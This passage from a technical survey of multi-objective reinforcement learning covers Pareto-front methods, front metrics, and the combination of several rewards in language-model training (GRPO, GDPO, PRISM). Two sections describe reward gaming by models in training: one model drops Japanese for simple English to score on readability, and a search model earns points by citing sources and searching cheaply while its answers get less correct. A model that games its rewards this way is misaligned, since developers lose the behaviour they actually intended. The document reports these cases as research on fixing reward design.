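*Optimistic linear support* (OLS) uses the results so far to choose the next weights. For the robot, it starts at the extremes, where the solver returns A with all the weight on parcels and C with all of it on charge. Both policies score 5.8 at w = 8/15, the weight at which the best known score is lowest. An undiscovered policy could score up to 9.53 there, because the best score at an intermediate weight can't lie above the straight line between the best scores at the extremes, 9 and 10. OLS therefore tests 8/15 next. The solver finds nothing above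 5.8 (B scores 5.07), so OLS stops with A and C. If the robot had also had a policy worth (7, 7), the solver would have returned it, and OLS would then have tested 1/3 and 2/3, where the new policy ties with C and A respectively.

The output is a convex coverage set, and if the solver is exact, OLS can verify that the set is complete. But the set can never contain B. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) points out that OLS also misses part of the front when policies may be random, because the front then includes the edges and faces between the corners that OLS finds. With two objectives, one can join neighbouring corners by straight lines, but with three or more, the corners alone don't show which combinations belong to the front. OLS also has to solve a full planning problem for every corner.

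### One network for all weights

Separate training runs also waste experience, since most of what an agent learns about the streets under one weighting still holds under another. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) trains a single network for all weightings. The network takes the state and a vector of weights as input and outputs a vector of Q-values for each action. After training, the user enters weights and the agent takes the action whose Q-values have the highest weighted sum.

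Their method, *envelope Q-learning*, changes the target in the Bellman equation. For weights **w**, the network should predict

**r** + γ**Q**(s′, a\*, **w**\*)

where a\* and **w**\* are the action a′ and weights **w**′ that maximise **w**·**Q**(s′, a′, **w**′). An earlier method searched only over actions and kept **w**′ equal to **w**. Suppose the robot is learning for a weight of 0.8 on parcels, and the best future the network predicts for that weight is (6, 4), with a score of 5.6. For a weight of 0.6, it has already learned to expect (10, 1). Under the weight of 0.8 that future scores 8.2, so the envelope update uses it at once, whereas the earlier method would have had to discover it again.

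In each training episode, the agent draws random weights and mostly takes the action that scores best under them. It stores each step and reuses it with many other weights. The loss first measures the distance between the predicted and target vectors, then gradually shifts to the difference between their weighted scores. Yang and colleagues prove that exact updates converge to the right score for every weighting, because each update shrinks the largest possible error by a factor of γ.

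One of their tests, Fruit Tree Navigation, is a binary tree whose leaves hold fruit with different amounts of six nutrients. Every leaf is the best choice for some weighting. With 64 leaves, envelope Q-learning scored 0.987 on a measure that combines the share of solutions found with the share of answers that were correct, against 0.914 for the earlier method. Both did worse with 128 leaves. In a version of Super Mario Bros. with five objectives, average utility roughly doubled, from 163 to 321, although results varied widely between runs. Yang and colleagues left OLS out of both tasks because computing all the crossing points is intractable with more than three objectives. (Li and colleagues did run it with four, but on problems with five or eight states.)

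Envelope Q-learning also did well on Deep Sea Treasure, but on a convex map. Like OLS, it can't find points in dents.

### Asking for a return

Reymond and colleagues do not use weights. Their *Pareto Conditioned Network* (PCN) takes as input the state, the return the user wants, and the number of steps in which to reach it, and outputs a confidence level for each action.

Training works like image classification, with actions as the labels. After each episode, the algorithm calculates the return that followed each step and how long that return took to collect. Suppose the robot delivers six parcels in a shift and ends with four units of charge. The first step becomes an example of what to do when the request is (6, 4). A step taken after two deliveries becomes an example for the request (4, 4), because four deliveries remained. The network learns to reproduce the action the robot took in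 each example.

This would only repeat old behaviour, so during training the algorithm sets targets slightly above the returns it has recorded. It picks an undominated return from its records and raises one objective by a random amount, at most one standard deviation. For example, it might turn (6, 4) into (7, 4). It subtracts rewards from the target as they arrive. Some of the resulting episodes beat the old ones and go into the records, from which the algorithm removes dominated and crowded returns.

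The subtraction also lets PCN reach concave parts of the front, because the remaining request reflects the rewards collected so far. B is therefore as easy to request as A. On the Deep Sea Treasure map, which has a concave front, PCN found all ten treasures, while the Radial Algorithm, which trains separate policies with different weights on their gradients, found only the two at the extremes. PCN also worked on a grid game with up to nine objectives, where the Radial Algorithm required too much computation beyond five.

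PCN is not guaranteed to find the whole front, and can miss any part that its exploration never comes near. It handles only discrete actions and works best in deterministic environments, because in a random one it records the return from a lucky shift as if the robot's actions had produced all of it.

### Ruling out regions

*Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) introduces Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), an algorithm with a convergence guarantee. IPRO tracks where undiscovered points on the Pareto front could still lie and uses a single-objective solver to search those regions.

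For the robot, IPRO first finds the highest and lowest value of each objective. This gives it A, C and a box from (3, 1) to (10, 9) that must contain the whole front. It then looks for a policy that is better than (3, 1) on both objectives, which excludes A and C because each only equals that corner on one. The solver uses a form of Chebyshev scalarisation, measured upwards from the corner, and returns B. IPRO can now rule out everything that B dominates, including D, and everything better than B on both objectives, because the solver would have returned that instead. This leaves two rectangles, one with more than six parcels and 1 to 4 units of charge, and the other with three to six parcels and more than 4 units. IPRO searches both, finds nothing, and stops with A, B and C.

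The corners of the unexplored regions also set a limit on how much IPRO can have missed. Before it finds B, any undiscovered point on the front must be within seven units of A or C on each objective. Finding B lowers this limit to three, and the two empty searches lower it to zero. A user can therefore stop early with a known margin of error. If the chosen margin divides the range of each of d objectives into k steps, IPRO needs at most kᵈ − (k − 1)ᵈ searches. For k = 10, this is 19 searches with two objectives and 3,439 with four.

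All this assumes a solver that finds a qualifying policy whenever one exists. Finding one is NP-hard for deterministic policies with memory, so Röpke and colleagues approximate the solver with three standard deep learning algorithms (PPO, A2C and DQN), which receive the rewards collected so far as part of their input. If a later search finds a policy in a region that IPRO had closed, IPRO corrects the earlier step.

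The table compares IPRO with PCN, envelope Q-learning and GPI-LS, another method that searches over weights. It gives the distance from each method's policies to the worst-covered point on the front, averaged over five runs, so lower is better. Minecart is a game with random outcomes and three objectives, fuel and two kinds of ore, and its designers gave it a convex front. Reacher has four objectives, the distances to four balls.

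| Method | Deep Sea Treasure | Minecart | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| PCN | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.50 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

Weight-based methods did best on Minecart and worst on the concave treasure map, as expected. IPRO was competitive in every environment when it used PPO or A2C as its solver, but it did poorly on Reacher with DQN, so in practice its guarantee depends on the quality of the solver. It also needed more training data than PCN on Deep Sea Treasure because it learns one policy at a time.

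For small problems with known probabilities, Li and colleagues can compute the front exactly if policies may be random. The achievable value vectors then form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. They prove that two corners joined by an edge almost always differ in their action in only one state, so one can find the neighbours of any corner on the front by changing one action at a time. With eight states and seven actions, that means checking 48 policies at each corner instead of all 5.8 million.

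The algorithm solves one weighted problem to find a first corner, then evaluates every neighbour that differs from it by a single change. It discards the dominated neighbours and builds the local faces from the rest. A face or edge belongs to the front if some set of strictly positive weights makes all its points equally good and better than everything else. The algorithm then repeats these steps at each new corner until none are left. It recovered every face in tests with three objectives, five or eight states and five to seven actions. For the robot, it would return the line from A to C, without B. An owner who rules out random policies needs a method like IPRO.

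### Scoring a learned front

One learned front can be better than another for some preferences and worse for others, so researchers need a way to summarize each front as a single number. The most common measure is *hypervolume*, the area (or volume, with more objectives) of all the returns that the learned policies dominate, measured from a fixed reference point. From (0, 0), policies A, B and C cover an area of 43. C contributes a block 3 parcels wide and 9 units high, B adds 3 by 4, and A adds 4 by 1. Without B, the area falls to 34. Researchers can compute hypervolume without knowing the true front.

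However, the ranking depends on the reference point. From (0, 0), the pair B and C covers an area of 39, and the pair A and B covers 28. From (0, −5), which is also worse than every policy, the ranking reverses, with B and C covering 69 and A and B covering 78.

Hypervolume can also make a poor front look nearly complete. In the experiments of Reymond and colleagues, the Radial Algorithm found only two of the ten treasures but reached 98 per cent of PCN's hypervolume (22,437 against 22,845). They also report the distance to the worst-covered point, which was 0.667 for the Radial Algorithm and 0.039 for PCN. But one missed point gives a bad score on that measure, even if a method has learned the rest of the front perfectly. The measure also requires the true front or an estimate of it. Röpke and colleagues estimated it by pooling the points that all their methods had found, so a point that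 every method missed didn't count against any of them.

*Expected utility* measures how well the set would serve a range of users. It is the average, over many sampled preferences, of the score of the best policy in the set for each preference. If all weights on parcels between 0 and 1 are equally likely, A and C have an expected utility of 7.63, and adding B changes nothing. If instead every user cares about the minimum of parcels and charge, adding B raises expected utility from 3 to 4. The measure is easy to interpret, but it depends on an assumption about who the users are. Röpke and colleagues sampled many increasing functions made of straight-line segments to avoid relying on weighted sums, but they acknowledge that their sample leans towards risk aversion.

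*Sparsity* measures the gaps between neighbouring policies, and lower is better. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calculates it by sorting the policies on each objective, adding up the squared gaps, and dividing by the number of policies minus one. A, B and C have gaps of 4 and 3 parcels and of 5 and 3 units of charge, so their sparsity is (16 + 9 + 25 + 9)/2 = 29.5. Removing C improves the score to 25, even though the robot loses its best policy for saving charge. Low sparsity therefore means little unless hypervolume is also high.

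### Recent results on robot control

Much of the recent work uses robots simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo, where the trade-off is typically between speed and energy use. The robots' actions are continuous, so envelope Q-learning and PCN cannot be used in their original forms.

An alternative to a single network is a population of policies. *PA2D-MORL* (Hu and Luo, 2024) improves each member in a direction that helps all the objectives at once, using the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible. If the gradients of two objectives are at right angles and one is twice as long as the other, the longer one gets a weight of 0.2, and a small step then improves both objectives equally. When the combined gradient is zero, no such direction exists, which is necessary but not sufficient for the policy to be on the front. Later in training, the algorithm finds the largest gaps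 in the front and further trains the policies on either side of them.

Liu and colleagues have a different objection to using a single network, which is that one set of parameters has to serve conflicting preferences. They use a *hypernetwork*, which takes the preference weights as input and produces the parameters of a separate policy network. They compared it with seven other methods on five MuJoCo tasks with two objectives each, over six runs. Its average rank was 1.8 for hypervolume and 1.6 for sparsity, compared with 2.7 and 2.2 for the runner-up, PD-MORL, which uses one network for all weights. On the four-legged Ant, the hypernetwork's hypervolume was 8.63 million against 7.48 million, but PD-MORL was slightly ahead on Walker2d, and three other methods beat the hypernetwork on Hopper. Much of the gain depends on blending the hypernetwork's output with a shared set of parameters. Without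 the blend, hypervolume on Ant fell to 1.39 million. The method uses weighted sums, so it still can't target dents in the Pareto front.

Weighted sums also cause difficulty for networks that take weights as input, because a network that varies smoothly with its input cannot easily reproduce the robot's jump from C to A at w = 8/15. In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) replace the weighted sum with smooth Chebyshev scalarisation. For finite problems with random policies, they prove that each set of positive weights then has exactly one best value vector, that every point on the front is best for some weights, and that the best vector moves gradually as the weights change. If the robot may mix A and C and there is very little smoothing, the best mix uses A on about 47 per cent of shifts with equal weights and about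 57 per cent with a weight of 0.6 on parcels.

To find these policies, Kubo and colleagues measure in each round how much a small increase in each objective would raise the utility of the current policy. They use these slopes to weight the objectives, then solve the resulting ordinary weighted problem with a penalty for moving far from the previous policy. After k rounds, the remaining error is at most proportional to 1/k. A deep learning version had the best average hypervolume rank among recent methods on eight MO-Gymnasium tasks, although the proofs don't extend to neural networks.

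All these methods train for several objectives from the start. MAPEX, an algorithm by Thakar and colleagues, instead starts with specialists already trained on one objective each. It reuses their stored experience and their *critics*, the networks that estimate future reward. Suppose A and C are the robot's specialists. MAPEX finds the gap between them and aims at its midpoint, (6.5, 5). It draws stored experience from the two specialists in the ratio 6.5 to 5, or about 57 per cent from A and 43 per cent from C. For each stored action, the critics estimate how much better it is than what the new policy would do, and MAPEX combines their estimates using the same weights. The new policy then imitates the stored actions, giving exponentially more weight to those with a higher combined estimate. MAPEX tests the new policy, adds it to the set and looks for the next gap.

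On five MuJoCo tasks, MAPEX produced fronts comparable to those of established methods that began from the same specialists. Thakar and colleagues say in one place that it used 0.001 per cent as many samples as those methods, but elsewhere that other methods used up to 1,000 times as much data, which would make the figure 0.1 per cent. Neither figure includes the data used to train the specialists, so the saving is largest for an engineer who already has trained specialists.

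The Foundation Pareto Flow Policy (FP2), which Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) present in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, learns from recorded data alone. Given a preference and a target return, it turns random noise step by step into a short sequence of states and actions. Training has three stages: a broad first stage on good and bad recordings, a second on the least dominated ones, and an optional third on a few examples of a new preference or task. To test whether FP2 could fill in missing preferences, the researchers removed 30 per cent of the data. After the second stage it had a higher hypervolume than MODULI, the strongest earlier method, in 11 of 12 comparisons on expert data. Over a wider set of 36 comparisons, the median gain was about 1 per cent in hypervolume and 29 per cent in sparsity. FP2 thus mostly fills gaps in the front and hardly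 pushes it outwards, which is plausible for a method that can only learn from existing recordings. (Its sparsity formula divides by the number of policies, without subtracting one, so the raw figures don't compare directly with those of Liu and colleagues.)

Users can also describe their preferences to FP2 in words, such as a request to run economically. Removing this text input made little difference on most tasks, but removing the numerical weights lowered the hypervolume on all six.

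### When the environment changes

A front describes one environment. If the robot moves to a hilly district where each delivery uses more charge, all its value vectors change, and the policy that suited an owner's weights may no longer suit them. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* tests whether one agent can learn good fronts for many variants of a task, with different starting states or different dynamics. If the agent can't observe which variant it is in, it has to infer this from what happens. The paper finds that current algorithms generalise poorly, based on evaluations that took more than 1,700 days of computing in total.

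Raw hypervolumes from different variants are hard to compare because they depend on the scale of the rewards. The benchmark therefore rescales each variant's front so that every objective runs from 0 to 1. It then divides the agent's hypervolume by that of the best known front, often one pooled from specialists trained on that variant alone, so a perfect agent scores 1. But the rescaling puts the reference point at the worst value of each objective on the front, and with two objectives the extreme policies then cover no area. For the robot, an agent that had learned only B would score 1, while one that had learned both A and C would score 0. This problem is smaller for fronts with many points between the extremes. The paper also defines a score based on expected utility, for tasks where the users' preferences are clear.

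FP2 has an easier task in new environments because it is allowed to train on a little data from each one. The researchers trained it on five of the six robot tasks, then gave it 1,000 training steps on the sixth. It did better than both a copy trained from scratch for the same number of steps and MODULI with the same preparation. The researchers say they can't yet tell how much of the benefit comes from learning about trade-offs and how much from general practice at controlling robots.

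## Balancing several rewards in language model training

Developers also train language models on several rewards. The policy is the model itself, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a *token* (a word or part of one). The model usually receives the rewards once, when the response is complete. One may depend on whether the answer is correct, others on whether the response is short enough or follows a required format, and another may subtract points for each call to a tool such as a search engine. Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization* that training many policies and choosing among them afterwards is inefficient for models this large. Developers therefore usually add up the rewards and train one model on the total.

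### Comparing responses to the same prompt

A widely used algorithm for this is *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Older algorithms train a second network to predict the reward and compare each response with the prediction. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other. If R is a response's total reward, its *advantage* is

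A = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes the tokens of responses with positive advantages more likely and those of responses with negative advantages less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go.

Several rewards can be combined by adding them and then normalising the sum (joint normalisation), or by normalising each reward and then adding the results (separate normalisation). Suppose a model writes four responses to a maths problem. Each response gets a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and a second reward of −1 for every 100 words.

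| Response | Correctness | Length penalty | Sum | Joint advantage | Separate advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −8 | −7 | −1.39 | −0.34 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 1.39 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1 | −6 | −5 | −0.28 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 | 0.28 | −0.55 |

The sums have a mean of −4.5 and a standard deviation of 1.80, so joint normalisation ranks the second response first, which is short and wrong. Both wrong answers get positive advantages and both correct ones get negative advantages. With separate normalisation, the correctness scores become 1, −1, 1 and −1, and the length scores become −1.34, 1.34, −0.45 and 0.45. The third response now comes first with 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, and the second gets −1 + 1.34 = 0.34. (Software that divides by n − 1 instead of n in the standard deviation gives 0.48 and 0.30, in the same order.)

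Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, trace the problem to how widely each reward varies. They prove that under joint normalisation, when the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between the advantage and a reward equals that reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total reward, so the most variable reward dominates. When the rewards are correlated, the formula has an additional term. In the example, the joint advantage has a correlation of 0.99 with the length penalty and −0.83 with correctness. Normalising each reward separately makes both correlations 0.23, which is low because the correct responses in this group are also the long ones.

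Separate normalisation also makes the advantages independent of each reward's units. Doubling the length penalty, to 1 per 50 words, would make the joint advantages depend even more on length but leave the separate ones unchanged. A developer could have fixed this group by hand by giving correctness any weight above 4, which puts the third response first. Separate normalisation is still a weighted sum, but its weights are set automatically for each prompt.

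### Tests of separate normalisation

Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one example it returned simple English, which scored 0.99 on the readability measure. The model's average accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and a judge model not used in training preferred its translations to the original model's only 35.6 per cent of the time. When each reward was normalised separately, the judge preferred the trained model 68.8 per cent of the time, although its accuracy and readability scores rose by only 0.01 and 0.02.

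*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, uses the same normalisation. It then sums the normalised rewards and normalises the total over the whole batch of prompts, so that advantages don't grow with the number of rewards.

The main argument for GDPO is that GRPO discards information. Suppose two responses are scored on two pass-or-fail rewards. If the first response fails both tests and the second passes one, GRPO assigns them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 (using n − 1 in the standard deviation). It assigns the same advantages if the second response passes both tests, whereas GDPO doubles them. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves more generally that when rewards are added before normalisation, responses with the same total are indistinguishable, however the total is made up.

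That is a defect only if the total is wrong. If the weights reflect what the developer wants, two responses with equal totals are equally good and should get equal advantages. The stronger argument for GDPO is that developers seldom know in advance how much each reward will vary. Separate normalisation can also lose distinctions. Liu and colleagues mention three responses that score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on another, and expect GDPO to tell them apart. Under their formula, the normalised scores cancel, so all three responses get an advantage of 0.

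GDPO mostly did better than GRPO in the paper's experiments. In one, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained to call software tools, with rewards for correct calls and correct format. Averaged over five runs, GDPO reached 32.8 per cent accuracy and 80.7 per cent correct format, against 30.2 and 76.3 for GRPO. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as some versions of GRPO do, gave 29.3 per cent accuracy and no correctly formatted responses. With three rewards for programming (tests passed, length and absence of bugs), GDPO passed about as many tests as GRPO, with fewer overlong responses and fewer bugs.

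Other studies have found smaller gains or none. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained four sizes of a coding model on seven rewards. Averaged over four benchmarks, GDPO and GRPO scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other at the three smaller sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at the largest. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) tried four variants of GDPO on a model that answers questions by searching, and none beat a single combined reward. Verma blames correlated rewards: a thorough search tends to produce a well-supported answer but also uses more resources, so the normalised scores partly cancel. Two of the four runs crashed or ran out of memory, which weakens this evidence.

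### Remaining problems with normalisation

In the worked example, separate normalisation still gives the correct first response −0.34 and the wrong second response 0.34. Giving every reward equal influence is a choice about priorities, and a poor one for most maths problems.

The relative weight of the rewards also changes from prompt to prompt. If 8 of 16 responses are correct, a correct answer scores 2 units more than a wrong one after normalisation. If only one is correct, the difference is 4.1. Normalisation therefore makes brevity count for less on problems that the model rarely solves.

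A third difficulty arises when responses hardly differ. Suppose the four length penalties were −5.04, −5.01, −5.03 and −5.02. Normalisation would give exactly the same values as before, so a difference of three words would count as much as one of 600. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for ordinary GRPO: other things being equal, a lower bound on the noise in each update is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. Normalising rewards separately means dividing by the spread of each one, and any of these spreads can be small.

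Hu and colleagues propose CorrGRPO, which keeps the summed reward and changes only the divisor. It subtracts the mean as usual, then divides by the square root of the sum of all correlations between the rewards, including each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. The size of the advantages then depends on how strongly the rewards correlate, and a reward with a large scale can't dominate the divisor. CorrGRPO had the highest average coding score at all four model sizes. At the largest, it scored 51.5 per cent, compared with 48.9 for GDPO and 47.3 for GRPO. But it can't change the order of responses within a group. In the worked example, the short wrong answer would still come first, with an advantage of 5.4 instead of 1.39. CorrGRPO therefore suits developers who have already chosen sensible weights.

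### Giving up correctness for easier points

Verma describes what can happen when they haven't. The search model's reward was a weighted sum of five parts: correctness, a bonus for answers supported by the retrieved text, and penalties for cost, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. At step 500 of training, the model gave exactly the right answer to about 26.8 per cent of held-out questions. By step 1,000 the training reward had climbed to about 0.50, but the share of right answers had fallen to 19.9 per cent. The model had learned to search economically and cite its sources, which was easier than being right. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Doubling the maximum response length did not help, since it collapsed again at step 1,416. (Two later evaluations of one checkpoint gave 30.8 and 23.1 per cent, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.)

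Changing the weights works poorly as a way to balance rewards when one is much easier to earn than another. Liu and colleagues trained models on maths problems with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. The models reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how many responses ran over the limit, and the number clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

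Giving the length reward only for correct answers was a more effective remedy. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

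With the plain length reward, both methods made responses much shorter but less accurate. GDPO with the conditional reward was the only combination that improved accuracy over the original model, but it also produced more overlong responses. The weights also became more reliable, in that lowering the length weight now steadily increased the number of long responses.

Verma used a gradual version of the same idea. The correctness score f runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit for partly right answers. The other four parts, added up with their weights, form a term b, and the reward becomes

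f + f·σ(f)·b

where σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). The multiplier f·σ(f) is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a fully right one. According to Verma, this stopped the model from trading correctness for easier points. The other rewards were still useful, since a model trained on correctness alone collapsed at around step 600 and made far too many tool calls.

If almost no response is correct, the multiplier is nearly always 0 and the other rewards have no effect. Verma suggests first training such a model on worked examples, or giving more partial credit. Penalties can also make wrong answers score higher than correct ones. If the length penalty in the worked example applied only to correct answers, the totals would be −7, 0, −5 and 0, with the wrong answers at 0. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for brevity avoids this. With bonuses of 0, 6, 2 and 4 that only correct answers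 can receive, the totals are 1, 0, 3 and 0. Verma's formula includes penalties, so a fully correct answer scores higher than a wrong one only if b is above about −1.37.

### Ranking responses by Pareto dominance

Instead of adding rewards, one can rank the responses in a group by Pareto dominance. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, do this for models that solve problems with the help of tools. Rank 1 contains the responses that no other response dominates, rank 2 those that only rank 1 dominates, and so on. A response's advantage is

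(number of ranks − rank + 1) + β(s − ½)

where s is its weighted reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within its rank, and β is at most 1. The weights therefore settle the order within a rank but can't lift a response above one from a better rank.

In the worked example, the third response dominates the first, because both are correct and the third is shorter. The second likewise dominates the fourth. The second and third share rank 1, so the choice between a short wrong answer and a longer correct one still depends on the weights. Worse, the second response outranks the first whatever the weights are, even though the first is correct.

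Li and colleagues' efficiency reward reduces this problem. It is highest for responses that use N\* tool calls, the fewest in any successful attempt so far, and decreases exponentially with distance from N\*. A correct response with N\* calls gets the maximum on both rewards and dominates every response that doesn't. Among the other responses, a wrong answer with N\* calls can still rank above a correct one with many unnecessary calls.

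Ranking is the second of two training stages. The first uses a weighted sum, multiplied by a factor between 0.5 and 2 that is larger when new results increase the hypervolume of the best trade-offs found so far. On the 500 problems of the MATH500 test, a small model trained in both stages got 80.0 per cent right with 0.9 tool calls per problem. Training with GRPO for correctness alone gave 77.8 per cent with 2.1 calls, and MO-GRPO gave 71.2 per cent with 2.0. Replacing the ranking with ordinary GRPO advantages lowered the result to 77.0 per cent with 1.0 call, so the ranking accounts for about three points. The results still depended a good deal on the weights. With 0.8 of the weight on efficiency, accuracy was 71.5 per cent with 0.6 calls.

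### One policy per reward

All these methods fix the trade-off during training. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, postpone it until somebody uses the model. Their method, PRISM, trains one policy for each reward, plus a negative policy that learns the kinds of response that fail on at least one reward. At each step, every policy gives each possible next token a score, or *logit*, which the model would normally convert into a probability. PRISM combines them as

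z = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … − γz⁻

where z⁻ comes from the negative policy, and then samples a token from the result. The user can change the weights α without retraining.

To save memory, the policies share one network and differ only in a short learned prefix. They can run in parallel, so a response takes about as long as usual, but three rewards require four times the computation.

On a tool-calling benchmark, PRISM reached 53.5 per cent accuracy and 95.2 per cent correct format, against 52.1 and 93.8 for GDPO. GDPO was 0.2 points ahead on a second measure of accuracy. PRISM's largest gain was on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 28.4 per cent of its responses were both correct and properly formatted, compared with 9.6 per cent for the best alternative. Most of that gain came from format, as accuracy alone was 33.0 per cent against 30.8. To test control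 over three rewards, Liang and colleagues gave one policy a weight of 0.55 and the other two 0.25 each. Each measure was best when its corresponding policy had the larger weight.

Kong and colleagues are more sceptical about combining trained models. They report that averaging the models' parameters can fail when objectives compete, and that mixing logits makes text noticeably less fluent. PRISM may avoid some of these problems by training on responses that the mixture produces. When Liang and colleagues trained each policy on its own responses instead, accuracy fell by one point.

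### When separate optimisation matches joint optimisation

For a single policy, one can compare the two kinds of normalisation directly. If σₖ is the standard deviation of reward k in the group, σ that of the total, and Aₖ the normalised score on reward k, then

joint advantage = (σ₁/σ)A₁ + (σ₂/σ)A₂ + …

Separate normalisation leaves out the factors σₖ/σ. The two methods therefore rank responses identically when the weighted rewards all have the same spread or are perfectly correlated. Neither condition holds in the worked example, where joint normalisation counts length 4.5 times as heavily as correctness.

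*Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (Adams, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound on how much a model loses on the joint objective when training normalises each reward separately. The bound is small when there are few rewards, the rewards are nearly independent and the groups are large. In a simulation, separate optimisation reached 94 per cent of the joint result with uncorrelated rewards and 83 per cent with conflicting ones. The condition about large groups is doubtful, because the two methods would disagree just as much if each of the four responses in the example occurred a thousand times. The simulation results also include values of up to 0.9 for a measure of agreement that can't exceed 0.5 under the paper's own definition.

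For separately trained policies, Liang and colleagues derive an exact result. Suppose training maximises a reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy μ, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The best policy for reward Rₖ then gives each response a probability proportional to μ·exp(ηRₖ), where a larger η means a weaker penalty. Raising each of these policies to the power αₖ and multiplying them gives

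μ^(α₁ + α₂ + …) · exp(η(α₁R₁ + α₂R₂ + …))

If the weights sum to 1, the mixture is exactly the best policy for the weighted sum of the rewards. If they summed to 2, it would count the reference policy twice. With a negative policy, the sum of the positive weights minus γ must equal 1, and the joint objective includes a matching penalty for failures. All the policies must share the same reference policy and η, and each must have reached its optimum.

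The result holds for probabilities of whole responses, while PRISM mixes one token at a time. Suppose two policies each start with "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. They agree on how to continue after "yes" but never continue in the same way after "no". The exact mixture would always start with "yes", because no complete response that starts with "no" is possible under both policies. A token-by-token mixture would start with "no" half the time, because the disagreement only appears later. This may partly explain the loss of fluency that Kong and colleagues describe.

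## Learning a separate value for each reward type

PRISM trains one policy for each reward and mixes the policies afterwards. Reward decomposition uses a single policy and learns a separate Q-value for each reward type. These Q-values can explain the agent's choice only if they are based on what the agent will do afterwards, and some learning rules produce Q-values that don't meet this condition.

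### Why the values add up

Suppose the reward at every step is a sum over types, R = R₁ + R₂ + … For a fixed policy, the Q-value of type k is the expected discounted total of that type alone, Qₖ(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗRₖ(sₜ, aₜ)]. The ordinary Q-value is then

Q(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ Σₖ Rₖ(sₜ, aₜ)] = Σₖ E[Σₜ γᵗRₖ(sₜ, aₜ)] = Σₖ Qₖ(s, a)

The middle step holds because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when the reward types are closely related (for example, if every crash also ends all progress). All the Q-values must use the same policy and discount factor.

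*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) proves the same result for weighted sums: if R = Σₖ wₖRₖ, then Q = Σₖ wₖQₖ. This requirement is less restrictive than it looks, because each Rₖ can be a complicated function of the state. The separate Q-values don't include the weights, so a designer can change the weights and recalculate the policy's total value without further learning. But MacGlashan and colleagues warn that the new total applies only to the old policy, and doesn't show how much reward the agent could get if it were retrained with the new weights.

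By contrast, the best achievable values for each reward type don't generally add up to the best achievable total, because different types may require different policies. Their sum is never smaller than the best total, and it can be much larger.

### From faster learning to explanation

Researchers first separated rewards to make learning easier. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built an agent from simpler subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process. Each subagent supplies a Q-value for every action, and a central arbitrator picks the action with the largest sum. In some problems, a subagent can ignore much of the state and many of the actions, so it has less to learn. The combined agent learns an optimal policy if the subagents use SARSA, an algorithm that learns from the actions the agent actually takes. It generally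 doesn't if each subagent uses Q-learning, which assumes that the next action will be the best one for that subagent's own reward. Russell and Zimdars gave a counterexample, according to *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

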